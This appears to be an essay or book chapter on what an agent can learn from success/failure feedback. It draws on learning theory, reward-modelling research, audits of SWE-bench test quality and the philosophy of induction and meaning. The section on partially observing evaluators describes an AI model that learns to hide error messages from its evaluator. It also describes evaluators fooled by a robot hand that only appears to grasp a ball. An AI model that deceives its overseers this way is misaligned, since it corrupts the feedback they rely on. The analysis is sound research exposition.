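The last row is what Dymetman calls the *filtered model*, the starting model restricted to valid answers. It is the closest to the starting model of all distributions that never give an invalid answer, with a divergence of 0.69, compared with 2.30 for a model that always gives answer 1. With β = 0.1, the filtered model scores 0.93 and the single-answer model 0.77. Both scores approach 1 as β shrinks, but the filtered model scores higher for every β above zero, and the two tie when β is zero.

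The verdicts only eliminated answers, so the proportions among the three that remain, 20 to 44 to 36, come entirely from the starting model.

Dymetman cites several studies in which training on verdicts made language models more accurate on a single try but reduced how many problems they could solve in many tries, sometimes to below the starting model's level. This suggests that the models had concentrated on a few answers instead of approaching the filtered model. He argues that this happens because a real model often can't represent the filtered model, so training can only produce one of several imperfect alternatives.

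He compares two of these models in the five-answer example. The varied model stays close to the filtered model's proportions and is valid 93% of the time. The concentrated model gives answer 3 on 88% of attempts and is valid 98% of the time. With β = 0.1, the varied model scores higher, at 0.89 to 0.86. Once β falls below about 0.064, the concentrated model scores higher, because the penalty no longer outweighs its extra 5 percentage points of validity. A language model can easily learn to repeat one valid answer word for word. Keeping many valid answers in the right proportions is harder, because the model must coordinate its choices throughout the text.

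Dymetman tested this on a tiny model that writes sequences of three symbols from a set of three. A sequence is valid if its first and last symbols match, which is true of 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The model chooses the third symbol based only on the second, so it can't copy the first. With 1/β = 5, training put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat one symbol throughout. With 1/β = 10, it put 97% on a single sequence.

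The model's limits explain only part of this. A model of this kind that produces only valid sequences can produce at most three of them, because the second symbol has to determine the first. But it could have kept all three repeating sequences. That would have been just as valid as keeping one and closer to the starting model, so it would have scored higher for every positive β. The final drop from three sequences to one must therefore have happened because training got stuck. Dymetman found a similar problem in a larger model that could represent the filtered model exactly. Training still collapsed when β was small, but starting from a solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse.

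He describes his general account as a qualitative prediction rather than a guarantee. He also discusses training methods that aim directly at the filtered model and reward covering its answers. He cites experiments, including some of his own with colleagues, in which these methods preserved more variety. In the three-symbol example, however, the model that best covered the filtered model's answers produced valid answers only about 39% of the time.

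A learner using any of these methods gets no information about which correct answers someone prefers. With the operator who accepts slow repairs but prefers fast ones, an agent that approached the filtered model would keep its initial mix of fast and slow repairs. An agent that collapsed onto one repair method might always be fast or always be slow.

### What a run of successes is evidence for

After the repair agent's year of success, thousands of conditions still fit the feedback. Successes alone, however varied, can't show which outcomes fall outside the operator's acceptable set, because the condition "any outcome will do" fits every success and only a failure can rule it out.

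A long run of successes is good evidence that further attempts of the same kind will succeed. If an agent fails on more than 1% of breakdowns, its chance of resolving 300 independent ones in a row is less than 5%, so a run of 300 makes a failure rate that high unlikely. This holds whatever condition the agent has learned, even if it has learned none. Chatterji and colleagues' learner keeps a list of weights that an engineer could inspect, but an agent that repeats a reliable routine doesn't need any representation of what the operator wants. The estimate depends on future breakdowns resembling past ones. If a type of disk failure affects one server in 10,000, a run of 300 will usually contain no case of it, so the agent's record won't show how it would handle one.

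## What if the check is wrong?

The repair agent could permanently rule out candidates because its check never erred, but real checks do. What the agent can still learn depends partly on how often the check errs, and even more on whether repeating the same attempt can change the verdict.

### Errors that repetition can remove

Suppose the operator's verdicts reach the agent through a faulty connection that flips each one with 20% probability, independently of the others. If the agent produces each of the 16 outcomes once, the chance that all 16 verdicts are right is 0.8^16, or 2.8%. A single flipped verdict removes "F and D" from the consistent set.

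The agent can instead repeat each outcome and go with the majority. With 25 repeats, the majority is wrong only if at least 13 verdicts flip, and the probability of that is

Σ C(25, j) × 0.2^j × 0.8^(25−j) ≈ 0.00037

where j runs from 13 to 25 and C(25, j) is the number of ways to choose which j verdicts flip. That is about 1 in 2,700. Over all 16 outcomes, the agent makes 400 attempts and has about a 0.6% chance of getting any of them wrong.

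The agent can save attempts by repeating each outcome only until one verdict leads the other by six. Each "resolved" multiplies the odds that the outcome is acceptable by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each "unresolved" divides them by 4, so a lead of six multiplies the odds in favour of the leading verdict by 4^6, or 4,096. The agent then errs on about one in 4,097 outcomes and needs an average of ten attempts per outcome.

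Majority voting works if the errors are independent and the chance of a flip is below one half for every outcome:

| Chance of a flip | Chance that the majority of 25 is wrong |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04% |
| 40% | 15% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 85% |

More repeats push the first two error rates towards 0 and the last one towards 100%. Repeating a check can therefore fail even when its average error rate is low. If a check flips 20% of verdicts overall but 70% of those on one unusual kind of repair, the majority verdict on that kind will almost certainly be wrong after enough repeats.

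An agent that knows how often the check errs can sometimes do better than one that follows the majority of verdicts. Suppose acceptable outcomes get "resolved" 90% of the time and unacceptable ones 60% of the time. An agent following the majority would accept everything, but one that knew both rates could accept only outcomes that get "resolved" more than 75% of the time, and eventually sort every outcome correctly.

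An error rate of 20% can also mean that the check is always wrong about the same 20% of outcomes. Repeating the check on one outcome 25 times then gives the same verdict 25 times, which makes the agent more confident but no more accurate.

### Errors that repetition confirms

Suppose the operator judges repairs from a dashboard that shows the alarm, the data and the log but not the fault. She wants the fault gone and the data intact ("F and D"), but she checks whether the alarm is silent and the data are intact ("A and D"). The two conditions agree on 12 of the 16 outcomes. They disagree on the four in which the data are intact and either the fault is gone or the alarm is silent, but not both.

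If the agent trusts the check and gets a verdict on every outcome, its consistent set shrinks to one member, "A and D". Nothing in the record looks wrong. The agent ruled out "F and D" the first time it repaired a fault and kept the data but left the alarm sounding, because the check returned "unresolved".

More verdicts can't correct for a wrong check. Imagine a second operator who uses the same dashboard and really does want "A and D". Both operators would give the same verdict on every attempt, so no record of verdicts could show which of them the agent was working for. Even unlimited verdicts therefore identify at most the condition the check applies, not the intended one where the two differ. If some outcomes are unreachable, the verdicts may not identify even the check's condition.

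The agent could allow for mistakes by assuming that the check is wrong about at most four outcomes. It would then have to keep every candidate that disagrees with the record on four outcomes or fewer, which is 2,517 of the original 65,536. "F and D" is back in the set, but the agent can no longer use the verdicts to choose it over the others. Even if the agent considered only plain lists of required features, 12 of the 16 would remain. The agent needs to know which outcomes the check gets wrong as well as how many it might get wrong.

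### An evaluator who sees only part of what happened

Suppose the agent knows that the operator can't see the fault and takes a silent alarm as proof that the fault is gone. The agent can then treat each verdict as a correct judgement of what she believes happened. When she rejects a repaired server because its alarm is still sounding, the agent learns that she doesn't want a broken server with a sounding alarm.

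Once the agent takes her blind spot into account, her verdicts give evidence about the eight outcomes in which the fault and the alarm match, but none about the other eight. This leaves 2^8, or 256, candidates, including both "F and D" and "A and D". The agent no longer settles on a wrong answer, but it can't tell which candidate is right.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied this problem for evaluators who choose the better of two attempts. The evaluator sees only part of each attempt, so she assigns a probability to every full sequence of events that could have produced what she saw. She then compares the attempts' average returns under those beliefs, making mistakes in the logistic pattern described earlier. With unlimited comparisons, a learner can work out the differences between these averages, but it still has to infer the actual returns from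 them.

This is sometimes possible, even for things the evaluator never sees. Suppose our operator sees that an alarm is silent. On servers with new monitoring software, she thinks the chance that the fault is gone is 90%. On servers with old software, which often crashes, she thinks it is 50%. A repaired server is worth x to her and an unrepaired one is worth y, whatever software it runs. If her comparisons show that she values a silent alarm on a new server 4 points more than on an old one, then

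(0.9x + 0.1y) − (0.5x + 0.5y) = 0.4(x − y) = 4

and x − y must be 10. The agent has found out how much she cares about the fault by knowing how her beliefs about it vary.

If every server had the new software, this would be impossible. A silent alarm would be worth 5 on average both with x = 6 and y = −4 and with x = 4 and y = 14, although in the second case she would prefer her servers broken.

Lang and colleagues prove a general condition for when the ambiguity disappears. Consider changes to the returns that leave the evaluator's believed average the same for everything she could observe. If some assignment of rewards to states would produce such a change, the learner can't tell the changed returns from the true ones. If there is no such assignment, unlimited comparisons determine the returns up to an added constant. They write the condition as

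ker **B** ∩ im Γ = {0}

where **B** is the table of the evaluator's beliefs and Γ turns rewards for states into returns. The first part, ker **B**, contains the changes she wouldn't notice, and im Γ contains the returns that rewards for states can produce.

In one example, an AI assistant installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package for computing on graphics cards. It can add a command that hides error messages. When the installation succeeds, the log looks the same with or without this command, so comparisons reveal only the average value of the two cases. A reward function can fit all the feedback while assigning enormous value to a successful installation with the command. A learner that adopted this reward function could have a reason to use the command and hide any errors, even though its model of the evaluator was exactly right.

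In the other example, the assistant installs Python and then NumPy, a mathematics package. By default the log contains nothing about NumPy, whether the installation succeeded or the assistant skipped it. The evaluator's beliefs would hide one kind of change to the returns, but no rewards for individual states could produce it, so there is no ambiguity about the returns.

In four small simulations based on these installations, a learner that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found the best policy three times, and a standard learner never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback was still ambiguous. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. How small the belief errors must be depends on the case. In the monitoring example, mistaking 90% for 85%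 changes the estimate of x − y from 10 to about 11.4. But if the operator's two beliefs were 52% and 50%, mistaking 52% for 51% would double the estimate.

Part of Lang and colleagues' result also applies directly to success-or-failure verdicts, which they don't analyse. If a verdict depends on the returns only through the evaluator's believed average, any change to the returns that keeps this average the same also keeps the verdict the same. Such verdicts therefore can't resolve an ambiguity that comparisons leave open.

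The theorem still applies if the verdicts are random and follow the logistic formula with a fixed standard, because enough repeats reveal the believed averages. But with a sharp threshold, the agent learns only which side of it each average falls on. If our operator accepts anything with a believed average of at least 0, she accepts silent alarms on both old and new servers, so the agent never sees the 4-point difference from which it worked out x − y.

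All of this requires the learner to know the evaluator's beliefs, and people don't assign probabilities to every possible history of a server. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace these probabilities with a list of features and how strongly the evaluator believes each is present. One of their examples comes from a 2017 experiment in which evaluators watched video of a simulated robot hand. The hand was sometimes only in front of a ball, but the evaluators thought it was holding the ball and approved. A learner that knew this could infer that they wanted the hand to grasp the ball.

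In their model, the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs, taken across everything she observes, cover all the combinations of features that can occur. They also show that the learner can use a broader model of her than the true one, as long as the broader model can represent every return function and pattern of feedback that the true one allows and leaves no ambiguity itself. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI systems, but the work is theoretical and they leave testing the proposal to others.

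### When the learner doesn't know which signal means success

Now suppose the operator's check is perfect, but she answers with a green or red light and has never told the agent which color means "resolved". The agent produces all 16 outcomes and gets green for four and red for twelve. Two explanations fit all of these signals. She may want "F and D" and use green for success, or she may want the opposite, a server that is still broken or has lost its data, and use red for success.

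*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021) introduced a research problem of the same name, in which the learner receives some feedback after each action but never sees the reward of 0 or 1 behind it. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) describes two environments that generate identical feedback but have opposite rewards. To tell them apart, it assumes a baseline policy whose reward is extreme in a known direction. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) also notes that learning is impossible unless something breaks this symmetry.

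One outcome with a known verdict would be enough for the repair agent to work out which light means "unresolved". If it is sure that nobody wants a broken server with no data, the light it gets for producing one must mean "unresolved". Similarly, the robot in *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) has to work out what a teacher's gestures mean, but it also has a reward function or feedback that it can already interpret.

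Restricting the candidates can also break the tie. If the agent assumes that the operator has a plain list of required features, it can reject "still broken or has lost its data", because no such list is equivalent to that condition.

*The Open Vault Challenge* (2019) turns this idea into a puzzle. A vault colours some digits yellow and others grey, and the user presses one of two buttons to show the colour of the digit she has in mind. In the harder levels, the buttons are unmarked. If she is thinking of 7, she always presses the same button when 7 is yellow. The vault can eliminate 3 if that button would have to mean yellow on one turn and grey on another for 3 to be her digit. But if 3 has always had the opposite colour to 7, both digits remain possible, with opposite meanings for the buttons, so the vault has to vary the colours.

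The puzzle grew out of research on robots and brain-computer interfaces. In a robot demonstration that Grizou describes, people could choose any word, such as "dog", to mean "correct". In 2014, Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues presented a general method in *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions*. They assumed that the learner has a finite list of possible tasks, including the right one, and knows how a user with each task in mind would judge each action, apart from occasional mistakes. They also assumed that each signal means either "correct" or "incorrect" and that its meaning stays fixed.

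For each task on the list, the learner assumes that the user wants that task and labels each of her signals so far "correct" or "incorrect" accordingly. It then trains a classifier on all but one of the signals, tests how well the classifier predicts the label of the one left out, and repeats this for every signal. Similar signals tend to get the same label under the right task but mixed labels under a wrong one.

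Grizou and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a T-shaped corridor. The user wants the agent to reach the left end of the crossbar, but the agent starts with both ends as possible goals. If it only moves left and right along the crossbar, the signals fit either goal equally well, with their meanings swapped. Moving only up and down the stem reveals what the signals mean, because "up" is correct for either goal, but not which end is right. The agent needs both kinds of move, so the method chooses actions for which the remaining explanations predict different signals.

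They tested the learner on a grid of 25 squares, any of which could be the goal. The signals included recordings of the brain's response to seeing a device make a correct or an incorrect move. Earlier systems classified these responses with about 80% accuracy after a calibration session of 30 to 40 minutes, so the learner had to handle frequent random errors as well as signals whose meanings it didn't know. With the brain recordings, it found the first goal without mistakes. With artificial signals that even a calibrated classifier identified correctly only 50–60% of the time, it couldn't identify a goal with confidence within 500 steps.

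Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues (2015), in *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials*, then tested the approach live with eight people. In 500 steps, the cursor reached an average of 6.88 correct targets and 1.50 incorrect ones. The first target took 165 steps on average and later ones took about 60, because by then the system's estimate of what the signals meant had improved. In simulations with the same people's signals, a conventional system that used its early steps for calibration reached fewer correct targets (3.97) but far fewer incorrect ones (0.10).

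The live system used two further facts to rule out swapped meanings. The cursor could announce that it had arrived, which is correct on only one square, and brain responses to errors have higher average power than responses to correct moves. The second fact came from earlier brain research, not from the user's feedback, so the system started with some information about what the signals mean, though much less than a calibration session would provide.

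### How often software tests are wrong

Software tests are useful for measuring faulty checks because engineers can inspect both the test and the problem it was meant to represent. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, gives an AI model a report of a bug or missing feature in a real program. The model changes the code without seeing the tests and succeeds only if every test passes. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these problems that experts screened for unfair tests.

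In February 2026, OpenAI reported that many unfair tests remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems, which the company chose because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests required particular details of the code that the problem didn't call for.
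- In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description didn't mention.
- The other 5.1% had a mixture of faults.

Tests that reject good work should be more common among problems that a model keeps failing, so the audit's 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. That figure represents 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500 if the rest had no flaws. Selecting problems this way also makes the audit a poor guide to how often tests accept bad work.

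One problem asked for a change that would let a diagram tool read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it uses. The tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a working solution that used a different name failed and would fail again if the tests were rerun. A learner that saw only the verdicts could eventually work out that passing required this name, but it couldn't learn that the people who wanted the diagrams didn't care what the function was called.

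OpenAI initially recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* used an automated filter to flag 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken, and only those were examined further. AI agents investigated them and a researcher made the final decisions, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 of them broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%, which could be too low if the filter missed some broken tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post, reports an independent audit of the whole set that put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. That category is narrower than OpenAI's, which also includes tasks whose tests were too easy to pass.

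The best models' success rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes could be incomplete solutions that weak tests accepted, and others could come from memory. In the earlier audit, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it recalled a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't. A model can therefore pass the check because it has already seen the answer, without inferring anything from the feedback.

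The opposite error, passing a wrong solution, is harder to notice because there is no failure to investigate. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the agents found tests that covered too little of the requested feature in 4.1% of all tasks, while the engineers found them in 9.4%. This was the largest disagreement between the two reviews.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) used a tool called PatchDiff to find code changes that passed the benchmark's tests but behaved differently from the developers' own fix. The researchers examined 77 of these suspicious changes and judged 22 (28.6%) incorrect. Extrapolating to all the changes that passed, they estimated that 11.0% were incorrect and that this had raised the reported success rates by 6.4 percentage points on average. The estimate assumes that incorrect changes were as common among the suspicious changes they didn't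 examine as among the 77 they did.

Running all of the developers' tests, rather than just those the benchmark used, would have missed 11 of the 22. Extra tests help only if they cover behaviour that the first ones left out. Not every difference from the developers' fix counted as a mistake, either. Some arose only with invalid inputs, for which the correct behaviour can be undefined, so even a better test may have no intended answer to check.

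## Can a preference for simple problems settle the matter?

On the servers where the repair agent could reach only four outcomes, 4,096 conditions fitted every verdict. The agent might do better to prefer the simplest of them, a preference philosophers call Occam's razor. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, explains that justifying this preference requires a reason to think it helps with aims such as making fewer errors. The agent can make errors about which verdict it will get and about what the operator wants. Learning theory offers a justification only for errors about the verdict.

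### Six lists out of sixteen

The agent can apply the preference strictly by considering only plain lists of required features. Six of the 16 lists fit its record on those servers: "F", "A", "F and A", and each of these with D added.

The verdicts are the same as before, so the drop from 4,096 candidates to 6 came from the assumption about form. If that assumption is false, the agent may or may not find out. If the operator also accepts an unrepaired server as long as there is a log entry, no list fits her verdicts, and the agent can tell that something is wrong. But suppose she wants the fault gone, and also wants a log entry if any data are lost. She then gives the same four verdicts as an operator who wants "F and D". Her condition isn't a plain list, so all six remaining candidates are wrong, but the agent can't tell this from the record.

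If the agent picks the shortest of the six, "F" and "A" tie with one feature each, and neither is what our operator wants. The agent passes over "F and D" because D has never affected a verdict. For the same reason, a learner that always picks the shortest list will leave out any requirement its attempts have never violated.

The agent could instead pick the longest list, "F, A and D". This is the cautious choice if the operator has a plain list in mind. Every feature she requires was present at every success, so the longest list includes them all, and she would accept anything that satisfies it. However, the agent would treat a good repair as a failure whenever a broken alarm kept sounding.

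The agent could also spread its belief over all six lists. Suppose it assumes that each extra requirement makes a list half as probable. Before any verdicts, this gives a probability of one third that D is on the list. After all four verdicts, "F" and "A" have a probability of about 27% each, the three lists with two features have 13% each, and "F, A and D" has 7%. The three lists that include D still add up to one third. The agent's belief about whether the data matter therefore comes entirely from its starting assumption, and further work on these servers won't change it.

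### What 282 verdicts guarantee

A standard theorem shows how far limiting the candidates helps with prediction. Let H be the set of candidates and |H| the number of them, and suppose that one of them always agrees with the check. The attempts are independent random draws from a fixed mix of outcomes. A candidate's *error* is the share of future attempts, drawn from the same mix, for which it predicts the wrong verdict. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that is still in the consistent set has an error below ε after

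(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

correct verdicts, where ln is the natural logarithm.

To prove the formula, suppose a candidate's error is at least ε. The verdict on a random attempt then fits that candidate with probability at most 1 − ε, so the probability that m verdicts all fit it is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| candidates this bad, so the probability that any of them survives is less than |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

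With all 65,536 conditions and ε = δ = 0.05, the agent needs (11.09 + 3.00) / 0.05 verdicts, which rounds up to 282. If it considers only the 16 lists, it needs 116. The first set is 4,096 times as large but requires only 166 more verdicts, because the number required grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

In *Occam's razor* (1987), Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues showed that any fast method of finding a nearly shortest hypothesis that fits the observations provides a fast learner in Valiant's sense. Short hypotheses help because there are few of them. For example, fewer than 2,048 descriptions have at most ten binary digits, so if one of them describes the operator's condition, 213 verdicts are enough. In their textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*, Kearns and Vazirani call the result a formal justification of Occam's principle, though in a restricted setting.

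The proof depends on the number of candidates, not their simplicity. An agent that chose 16 of the 65,536 conditions at random would also need only 116 verdicts, provided the right one was among them. Choosing simple conditions is better than choosing at random only if operators tend to want simple things, and the theorem gives no reason to think they do. Sterkenburg notes that researchers have used formal results of this kind to argue both for and against a justification of Occam's razor.

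The guarantee also applies only to attempts drawn from the same mix as before. On the restricted servers, all 4,096 surviving conditions predict every verdict correctly, so the agent has the low error that the theorem guarantees but still can't tell which condition the operator has in mind. If it then moves to servers without spare disks, where a third of the repairs that clear the fault also wipe the data, "F" will give the wrong answer for every repair in that third. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the mix of outcomes has changed.

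If all 16 outcomes were equally likely, the same 282 verdicts would be enough to identify the intended condition with 95% confidence. Any wrong condition would misjudge at least one of the 16 outcomes, or 6.25% of attempts, so a condition with an error below 5% would have to be the right one. When the operator wants one exact combination of 20 settings, identification again takes far more attempts than prediction. The formula gives 338 random attempts for prediction, while finding the combination takes about 524,000 on average.

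### Simple in which language?

The shortest condition also depends on the words available for describing outcomes. Suppose the agent gets a different monitoring tool that still reports A, D and L but replaces F with a feature M. M is true when the alarm is silent and the fault is gone, or when the alarm is sounding and the fault remains. The new features describe the same 16 outcomes. The agent can still work out F, because the fault is gone exactly when A and M are both true or both false.

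On the restricted servers M is always true, and only four plain lists of the new features fit the verdicts: "A", "A and M", "A and D", and "A, M and D". This time there is a single shortest list, "A". The operator's condition, "F and D", is no longer a candidate because no plain list of the new features can express it. If the tool had reported F and M and left out A, the shortest list would have been "F".

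Whether M seems artificial depends on which features we start with. We build M out of F and A, but someone who had always used the new tool would have to build F out of A and M, and could call F artificial for the same reason.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this problem famous. He first pointed out that evidence supports some generalisations and not others, even when they have the same grammatical form. For example, finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but finding that one man in a room is a third son does not support the claim that every man in the room is.

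His best-known example uses an invented colour word, "grue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) defines a thing as grue if it is examined before some future date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the record fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the second implies that the first emerald examined after the date will be blue. The repair agent has candidates like this too, such as "F and D this year, and L from next year", which until the end of the year fits every verdict that "F and D" fits.

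Rudolf Carnap replied in 1947 that the definition of "grue" mentions a particular time and the meaning of "green" doesn't. Goodman answered by adding a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise, so for that person the definition of "green" would mention a time. The two languages have the same structure, so no rule about the form of words can favour ours.

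### Familiar words and natural kinds

Goodman's own solution relies on how words have been used in the past. People have used "green" in many predictions, both successful and unsuccessful, and "grue" in almost none, so "green" is better *entrenched*. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well but conflict, Goodman rejects the one with the less entrenched words.

This helps the repair agent with its stranger candidates. People often ask for working machines and undamaged data, but rarely for something that becomes a request for paperwork on 1 January. It doesn't help with "F" and "A", because people also often ask for an alarm to stop. When two conflicting hypotheses fit the evidence and neither uses better entrenched words, as here, Goodman calls both *nonprojectible*, and the evidence doesn't justify extending either to new cases.

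Another difficulty is that entrenchment describes how people choose words but doesn't explain why their choices should lead to true predictions. Goodman didn't think anyone could explain that. In his view, we justify our methods of reasoning by adjusting general rules and particular judgements until they agree, and we can't demand more. But Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, argues that the solution fails even on Goodman's terms, because facts about which words are entrenched are no easier to establish than facts about which classes matter in nature. The paradox in his title concerns what makes it true that someone was following one rule rather than another that has given the same answers so far. If we can't tell whether earlier speakers meant green or grue, we can't tell which one they entrenched.

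Other philosophers say that "grue" picks out an unnatural property, a reply that Speaks (2006) discusses in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*. Green things resemble one another in colour, whichever words we start with, but a grue thing examined early doesn't resemble one examined late in that way. This may be a good answer for emeralds, but it is less useful for working out what somebody wants, because people want things because of their interests. An operator's idea of acceptable data loss, for example, needn't match any division in nature.

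Entrenchment is arguably more useful for goals than for emeralds. The colour of an emerald doesn't depend on how anyone talks, but people often learn what to ask for from other people's requests, so earlier requests are evidence about the next one. An agent that knew what hundreds of other operators had wanted could reasonably conclude that this operator probably cares about her data. People bring this kind of background knowledge even to an unfamiliar game. But this knowledge is additional evidence about operators, and the agent couldn't have got it from the verdicts by preferring simple conditions.

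### Quine on assent and dissent

So far, the operator has had a definite condition in mind, but the agent has lacked the evidence to find it. In 1960, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that with language there may be nothing definite to find.

He imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has translated. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist can then ask "Gavagai?" in other situations and note whether the speaker assents or dissents, which is feedback with two values, like the operator's. The linguist must also work out which answer means "yes". If the speaker answers some questions with "Evet" and others with "Yok", the linguist can repeat the speaker's own remarks and see which word comes back. People usually agree with what they have just said, so that word probably means "yes".

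Quine's argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. The evidence for a translation consists of how speakers are disposed to answer, including how they would answer in situations that never arise.
2. These dispositions can show that "Gavagai", as a complete sentence, is correct when a rabbit is in view.
3. They don't show what the word refers to. It could refer to rabbits, to brief stages in the life of a rabbit, or to attached parts of a rabbit. Whenever one of these is present the others are too, and anyone who points at one points at them all.
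4. Asking "Is this the same gavagai as that?" would help only if the linguist already knew which expression meant "the same as". If that expression meant "a stage of the same animal as", the answers would fit rabbit stages just as well.
5. Two linguists could therefore write conflicting translation manuals that both fit everything speakers are disposed to say, with each adjusting the rest of the dictionary to suit its choice for "gavagai".
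6. Nothing beyond these dispositions makes a translation correct, so where the manuals conflict, neither is right or wrong.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the indeterminacy thesis implies that there is no fact of the matter about the correct translation. This is more radical than ordinary doubt about which translation is correct.

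Quine considered whether simplicity could decide between translations that fit the evidence equally well. If one native expression is short and another long, linguists will translate the short one as "rabbit" and the long one as "rabbit part", reasoning that people tend to have short words for conspicuous whole objects. Quine accepted this as a working rule, as long as nobody took it for a law about how people speak. In his view, the rule produces a usable dictionary but doesn't uncover a hidden fact about what the speakers meant.

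Most objections to the argument are to its sixth step. One is that someone fluent in both languages would know the right translation. Quine replied that a second bilingual could speak both languages in exactly the same way and still pair up their sentences differently. Another objection is that theories in physics also go beyond the evidence, and we don't conclude that there are no facts about electrons. Quine answered that we always speak from within some theory of the world, which stays fixed while we ask what is true, and that we have no similarly settled background for choosing a translation manual. A critic can reasonably find this unconvincing, since it relies on how people happen to treat the two subjects. A more direct way to reject the sixth step is to identify something else that fixes meaning, such as what causes people to use a word or how their ability to use it developed.

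Alternatives like those in Quine's rabbit example add nothing to the repair agent's 4,096 candidates. The same outcomes satisfy both "there is a repaired server" and "there is a stage of a repaired server", so the two count as one candidate, just as two wordings of "F and D" do.

### What is the frog snapping at?

Theories that explain meaning by causes face a version of this difficulty. Suppose a mental state represents whatever causes it. Joan sees a small fox in poor light and thinks there is a cat. We want to call this a mistake, but the fox did cause the state, so on this theory the state represents "a cat or a small fox", and Joan is right. The state would also represent anything else that caused it, so she could never be wrong. Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*, after the logician's word for "or".

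The problem also arises when no one makes a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that asking someone what kind of animal Fido is can cause a thought about dogs. That thought isn't false, but a theory still has to explain why it is about dogs and not about the question. Fodor's own solution, which the encyclopedia's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls the asymmetric dependency theory, ranks the causes by which one depends on the other. Foxes cause cat thoughts only because cats do, but cats would still cause them even if foxes didn't.

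Teleological theories try to rule out the wrong causes by appealing to function. On these theories, a state represents what natural selection has given it the function of responding to, or of helping the animal deal with. Fodor's earlier frog example was an objection to these theories. If flies and small, dark, moving things always coincide, the history of selection doesn't show which of them the frog's visual system has the function of detecting. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake if that function is to detect flies, but not if it is to detect small, dark, moving things.

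Fred Dretske raised a related problem using ocean bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that align with magnetic north and so guide them down to sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim up and die. This is misrepresentation only if the magnets' function is to indicate where that sediment is, because if their function is to indicate local magnetic north, they worked correctly.

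Giving the bacteria a second sense wouldn't be enough, because their inner state could then represent "magnetic north or dim light". Dretske therefore required that a creature be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same distant thing, so that there would be no finished list of nearby signals for the state to represent instead. Critics dispute whether learning has this effect. The requirement also seems to imply that an animal's inborn senses can't make mistakes, and Dretske later appears to have dropped it as a general rule.

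Ruth Millikan looks at what happens after the signal. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) explains her distinction between a signal's producer, such as a monkey that gives an alarm call, and its consumer, the monkey that responds. The frog's visual system is a producer, and the mechanism that shoots out its tongue is the consumer. Millikan asks what had to be true for the tongue mechanism to do its job in the normal way on the past occasions when it helped frogs survive. There had to be food, so on her theory the signal represents frog food, whatever the food's colour or size.

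Millikan's critics say that this gives the wrong results in other cases. When the kimu climb their hill to see red, their inner state would represent a place without snorf, rather than anything red, even though they may never have seen a snorf. Millikan accepts this result. She argues that the properties an animal represents can differ from the ones that cause its inner state, since a tortoise can presumably represent something as food even though it can't see that the thing is nutritious.

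Millikan answered the earlier objection about infected food and crows by saying that the frog's visual system couldn't have the function of producing such a specific signal, because the light reaching its eyes carries no information about infections or crows. The philosopher Manolo Martínez disputes this reply. Karen Neander and Peter Schulte argue that Millikan's theory fits poorly with the science of vision, in which the brain represents an object's surface features before anything deeper, such as whether it is nutritious.

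Neander's theory focuses on the producer of the signal. Natural selection can only favour sensitivities that some animals have. Frogs' visual systems responded to small, dark, moving things but never to nutritional value as such, so only the first sensitivity could be selected for. On this theory, the signal therefore represents small, dark, moving things. By the same reasoning, the kimu represent red.

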